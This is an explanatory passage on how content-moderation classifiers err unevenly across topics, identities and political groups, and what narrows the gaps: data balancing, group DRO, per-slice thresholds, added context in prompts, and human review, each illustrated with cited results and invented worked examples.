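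The same calculation for supporting a station's own side gives a false difference of about 10 points, while the reported difference is about 30 (70% for Fox News and 39% for MSNBC). The finding that Fox News supported its own side more is therefore much more reliable than the finding that it attacked the other side more. The calculation assumes that precision and recall are the same on every station, but the 250 segments are too few to establish this.

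The researchers also used design-based supervised learning with those 250 segments to recheck which features went with a conservative or liberal rating. Support for Republican views remained the strongest sign of a conservative rating, adding 21 points instead of 17. The standard error grew from 0.16 to 2.8 points, a more realistic measure of the uncertainty. The recheck did not cover the differences between stations.

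Comparing models would be an especially poor way to detect a bias they share about names. The transcripts name politicians, and probably presenters too. In the test by Elbouanani and colleagues, seven models all judged the same sentences differently depending on the politician named, generally to the disadvantage of the right. If the models in the television study reacted to famous names in similar ways, they would agree because of a shared bias rather than because their ratings were accurate. Researchers could check this by replacing the names in a sample of segments and rating them again. They could also hand-label a random sample from each station, but the existing 250 segments amount to only about 42 per station.

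## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost?

Researchers can use hand-labelled posts to correct a classifier's counts, which can make a finding sound despite the classifier's errors. This correction changes no individual label, so it doesn't help someone whose post a platform wrongly removed. Helping that person requires changing the classifier or how the platform uses its output. Developers can change the training data, the training procedure, the threshold, the information supplied with each post, or the share of posts that people decide. Any of these changes can improve accuracy on content the classifier handles poorly while reducing it on other content.

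### Balancing and adding training data

When most training posts about an issue or group are toxic, a classifier learns to treat the subject as a sign of toxicity, as happened with the word "gay" in Wikipedia comments. Developers can remove that cue by balancing the data so that toxic and harmless posts are equally common for each issue or group. They either discard posts from the larger categories or reweight the data so that training uses posts from the smaller ones more often.

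Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested both methods on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that crowd workers labelled as toxic or harmless and marked for mentions of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. In the training data, 16.4% of the comments that mentioned one of these identities were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. The table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy on its worst slice, where each slice combines a label with the mention of an identity:

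| Training data | Accuracy on the worst slice |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.3% |
| Labels balanced overall, by discarding | 51.2% |
| Labels balanced overall, by reweighting | 67.5% |
| Labels balanced with and without an identity mention, by discarding | 71.8% |
| Labels balanced with and without an identity mention, by reweighting | 72.0% |

When the balancing took identity mentions into account, discarding comments worked as well as reweighting them, although it used only about 51,000 of the 269,000 training comments. Discarding harmless comments without regard to identity made results on the worst slice 10 points worse than with no balancing.

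Someone has to annotate which comments mention which identity, and Idrissi and colleagues found that these annotations matter most when a developer chooses among trained classifiers. Across four datasets, two of them images, choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-slice accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Change is Hard* that a developer without these annotations can choose the classifier that has the highest accuracy on its worst label. On CivilComments, this lowered worst-slice accuracy by about 3 points compared with an ideal choice, whereas choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by about 14.

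Balancing also inflates a classifier's toxicity scores. If toxic and harmless posts are equally common in training, a post with uninformative wording scores 0.5 on every issue, even if only 3% of the platform's posts are toxic. A post whose true chance of being toxic is 50% would score about 0.97. A developer who balances the data and leaves the threshold at 0.5 will catch more abuse but also flag many more harmless posts.

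Collecting more posts can help when a slice is too small to learn from, as Shah and colleagues showed in an experiment, but the posts have to be labelled. If 3% of posts about an issue are toxic, finding 500 toxic ones means labelling about 16,700 randomly chosen posts. Searching for hostile words reduces this work, but it can recreate the link between subject and label that balancing is meant to remove. New posts also won't help if the labels are skewed, a problem that mixed annotator panels are meant to address.

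Slices defined by the author are harder to balance because platforms often don't know who the author is. In *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, Wang and Singh (2023) used Twitter posts from survey participants who agreed to link their accounts to their answers. Classifiers trained without the participants' gender were still biased, because other features of the posts were correlated with it. Weakening that correlation reduced the bias with very little loss of performance, even when a program had to guess the gender. Wang and Singh chose gender partly because programs can infer it very accurately. Programs can't infer ordinary users' politics that accurately, so the method may not work for political slices.

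### Training for the worst slice

Standard training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is on the training posts. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever slice is doing worst:

- Standard training: minimise the average loss over all posts.
- Group DRO: minimise the largest of the slices' average losses.

Suppose a training set has 800 posts about the economy and 200 about abortion. One classifier has a loss of 0.1 on the economy and 0.6 on abortion, and another has 0.2 and 0.4. Standard training minimizes the average loss, so it selects the first classifier, whose average is 0.20 rather than 0.24. Group DRO minimizes the largest loss on any slice, so it selects the second, whose largest loss is 0.4 rather than 0.6. In practice, group DRO repeatedly raises the weight of the slices with the highest losses.

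Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a classifier to reduce its loss on the slice where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this fails if the network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, because every slice then has almost no training loss and there is nothing to prioritise. Stopping training early solved the problem. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-slice accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

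The best-known results on toxicity come from *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for classifiers that face different data from what they were trained on. Its version of CivilComments has 16 slices, made up of the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of the eight identities. The slices concern who a comment mentions, not who wrote it. The classifiers were small versions of BERT, and the figures are averages over five training runs:

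| Training method | Accuracy on all comments | Accuracy on the worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting, labels balanced | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, slices by label | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO, slices by label and mention of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO improved accuracy on the worst slice by 14 points, but balancing the two labels alone achieved almost all of that gain. Group DRO also lowered overall accuracy from 92.2% to 89.9%, which means about 13,500 errors instead of 10,400 on the 133,782 test comments.

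The kind of error changed too. The standard classifier missed about 43% of the toxic comments that mentioned religions other than Christianity and Islam, and group DRO with slices by label reduced this to 28%. Since overall accuracy fell while the classifier caught more abuse, most of the new errors must have been harmless comments that it flagged. Those false alarms were very uneven:

| Comments that mention | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
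|---|---|---|
| Black people | 28% | 20% |
| White people | 27% | 21% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 24% | 26% |
| Muslims | 19% | 28% |
| Women | 10% | 26% |
| Christians | 7% | 31% |

The researchers then tried to fix the worst of these slices by training on mentions of Black people specifically. Accuracy improved slightly on the slices about Black people but got worse on some others, such as harmless comments that mentioned LGBTQ+ people.

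Group DRO stood out less in later studies. Idrissi and colleagues found that it reached 69.9% on the worst slice, slightly below simple reweighting. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets without giving any of them the identities mentioned in the comments. Group DRO could then only balance the two labels, and it scored 61.5% on the worst slice of CivilComments, against 63.2% for standard training. The best method reached 68.6%. Across several datasets, classifiers that did better on their worst slice tended to have lower precision on their least precise label, so a larger share of their flags were wrong.

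Gains on the chosen slices may not carry over to narrower ones. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) rescored classifiers on 72 slices of CivilComments, including comments that mentioned two identities, such as Black and female. Worst-slice accuracy dropped for every method, including group DRO.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) extended group DRO to guard against unusual data that the slices don't capture. On CivilComments, its method raised worst-slice accuracy by 49 points, to 51.6%, but lowered average accuracy by 6 points, to 82.8%, which means it made over 50% more errors than the standard classifier. The worst-slice gain was large mostly because the standard classifier in that test got only about 2% of its worst slice right. The improved classifier still did worse on its worst slice than the standard classifier in WILDS.

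Other changes to training also reduce errors on some content while increasing them on other content, as the extra training signals did for Chatterjee and Bauer's stance classifier. Shah and colleagues had a classifier estimate whether each word in a post was used hatefully before it judged the whole post. Accuracy rose on ten of 15 target groups, and the lowest score rose from 41% to 56%. But accuracy fell on posts about women, disabled people, South Asians and Hispanic people, and overall accuracy fell from 78% to 77%. Some groups had so few posts that chance could explain the changes. Combining differently trained classifiers may be safer, since Feng and colleagues improved overall scores by combining left- and right-leaning versions of theirs.

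### Setting a separate threshold for each slice

A platform can also leave the classifier alone and change the score at which it flags a post. Suppose a classifier flags everything that scores above 0.5. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts about taxation and 15% of those about immigration. The platform raises the threshold for immigration to 0.7, which equalises the rates:

| | Taxation, threshold 0.5 | Immigration, threshold 0.5 | Immigration, threshold 0.7 |
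|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 of 900 (5%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Abusive posts missed | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Total errors | 65 | 155 | 85 |

The new threshold wrongly flags 90 fewer harmless posts but misses 20 more abusive ones. This is an improvement unless missing an abusive post is more than 4.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. The result depends on how common abuse is. If half of the immigration posts were abusive, the new threshold would wrongly flag 50 fewer harmless posts but miss 100 more abusive ones, increasing total errors. The platform could also equalise the false-positive rates by lowering the threshold for taxation until it wrongly flagged 15% of harmless posts there too. This would catch more abuse but also flag more harmless posts.

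Separate thresholds are easiest to justify when the same score is less reliable in one slice than in another. Thresholds chosen to correct this generally won't also equalise the error rates, because the fairness criteria conflict.

Separate thresholds are much more contentious when the slices are political. If thresholds vary by the author's party, a platform might remove an insult posted by a Democrat and leave up the same insult posted by a Republican, or the reverse. A defender of separate thresholds could reply that a single threshold already treats the parties differently, since harmless posts from one side come down more often. The two sides disagree about whether equal treatment means the same decision for people who wrote the same thing or the same rate of wrongful removal for people who broke no rule.

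The second argument also depends on the gold labels being unbiased, because thresholds based on biased labels would reproduce the annotators' bias. The platform would also have to find out each author's politics.

Setting thresholds by issue avoids classifying authors but still isn't neutral. Parties post about different things and get corrected on different issues, so a lenient threshold for posts about health would benefit one party more than the other. A lenient threshold would also expose people targeted by abuse on that issue to more of it, and they may not belong to either party.

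### Giving the model more context

Giving a language model a written policy, the surrounding thread or facts about the speaker should help most with errors the model makes because it lacks that information. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* suggests that these include false positives on reclaimed slurs. One of its models, GLM, flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. In comparisons of identical wording across groups, most of the gaps in false positives shrank toward zero, but the gaps in missed hate remained.

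Knowing that the speaker belongs to the group could therefore prevent most of GLM's extra false positives, but it wouldn't help with the hateful sentences about women that Hy4 missed. A platform would also have to collect data on users' ethnicity or sexuality, or trust what they claim about themselves.

A policy can list exceptions to its rules. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that learns written exceptions, each with limits on when it applies, and reduces false positives on particular groups without retraining the model. For example, an exception might allow a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it, unless the post also insults another user. People can read and challenge a written exception more easily than a change to a model's weights, but they can also learn to disguise abuse as a quotation.

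Past decisions can show how moderators interpret a rule. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* tested the model Jev on Reddit comments, giving it the forum's rules, five similar past decisions, or both. Half of the comments broke a rule, so approving every comment would be 50% accurate.

| What Jev received | Right overall | Broken rule correctly identified | Harmless comments approved |
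|---|---|---|---|
| All the rules | 52% | 37% | 67% |
| Past decisions only | 59% | 26% | 91% |
| Both | 56% | 44% | 69% |

Past decisions alone gave the highest overall score, but only because Jev approved far more comments and missed more violations. Giving Jev both the rules and past decisions was the only option that reduced both kinds of error compared with the rules alone.

The effect of providing both varied by type of rule. Accuracy rose from 38% to 47% on rules about staying on topic and from 62% to 65% on civility. On hate speech it rose from 54% to 57%, or about four more correct answers out of 144 comments. On rules against political content it rose from 51% to 52%, or about two more out of 166. Accuracy on sexual content fell from 58% to 54%. More context raised the average, but the gap between civility and hate speech stayed at about 8 percentage points.

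Adding information such as the discussion, the original post and the user raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 55.0% to at most 57.7%. Some context makes a model worse. When Laya was given similar labelled posts from the HateXplain collection, it flagged 97% of posts as offensive, although only about 42% were. Its F1 rose from 57 to 59 because it missed almost no offensive posts, but its AUC dropped from 0.60 to 0.52, so it could hardly tell offensive posts from the rest.

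A prompt can also tell the model whose point of view to take. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge hate speech against six minority groups while playing either a member of the group or a member of the corresponding majority. The model identified hate speech more accurately as a group member for every group when the personas were brief, and for most groups when they were more detailed. The finding doesn't carry over easily to political groups. In the experiments by Civelli and colleagues, the larger Llama model caught more attacks on its persona's own side, so matching the persona to the party being criticized could flag more legitimate criticism of both parties.

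### Leaving doubtful posts to people

A platform can let the classifier decide the posts it is confident about and send the rest to moderators. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that the decisions left to the classifier become more accurate on average, but often not for the group it classifies least accurately.

In a sentence-comparison task, dropping the half of the cases that the classifier was least sure about raised accuracy on the worst slice from 65% to 75% and on the next-worst from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CivilComments, accuracy on the worst slice sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the classifier left out more comments.

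Sending uncertain cases to human review can miss many errors in the worst slices because the classifier makes those errors confidently. For example, veiled hatred with a very low score never reaches a moderator. When Jones and colleagues first used group DRO to make accuracy similar across slices, leaving out uncertain cases helped every slice. Human review therefore works best after a developer has narrowed the gap in the classifier.

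Even when review works well, the delay falls unevenly. In this invented example, moderators correct every error that reaches them:

| | Taxation | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the classifier decides everything | 50 | 170 |
| Posts sent to moderators | 100 | 350 |
| Errors among those posts | 30 | 105 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 65 |

Moderator review cuts total errors from 220 to 85 and narrows the gap from 12 points to 4.5, but immigration posts are 3.5 times as likely to wait for a moderator. If the platform hides posts while they wait, their authors lose readers, which matters a great deal for a post about tomorrow's vote. If it leaves them up, abusive posts can keep harming the people they attack.

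The share of posts that people must review also depends on the task. When limited to cases where its confidence was at least 0.8, Jev could decide 72% of Bluesky posts but only 41% of comments in the broader Reddit test, and it got about a third of those Reddit comments wrong. Moderators in such forums would have to review most comments and still check the rest for mistakes. Languages with too few moderators would benefit least from this arrangement, as Arabic did in the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues.
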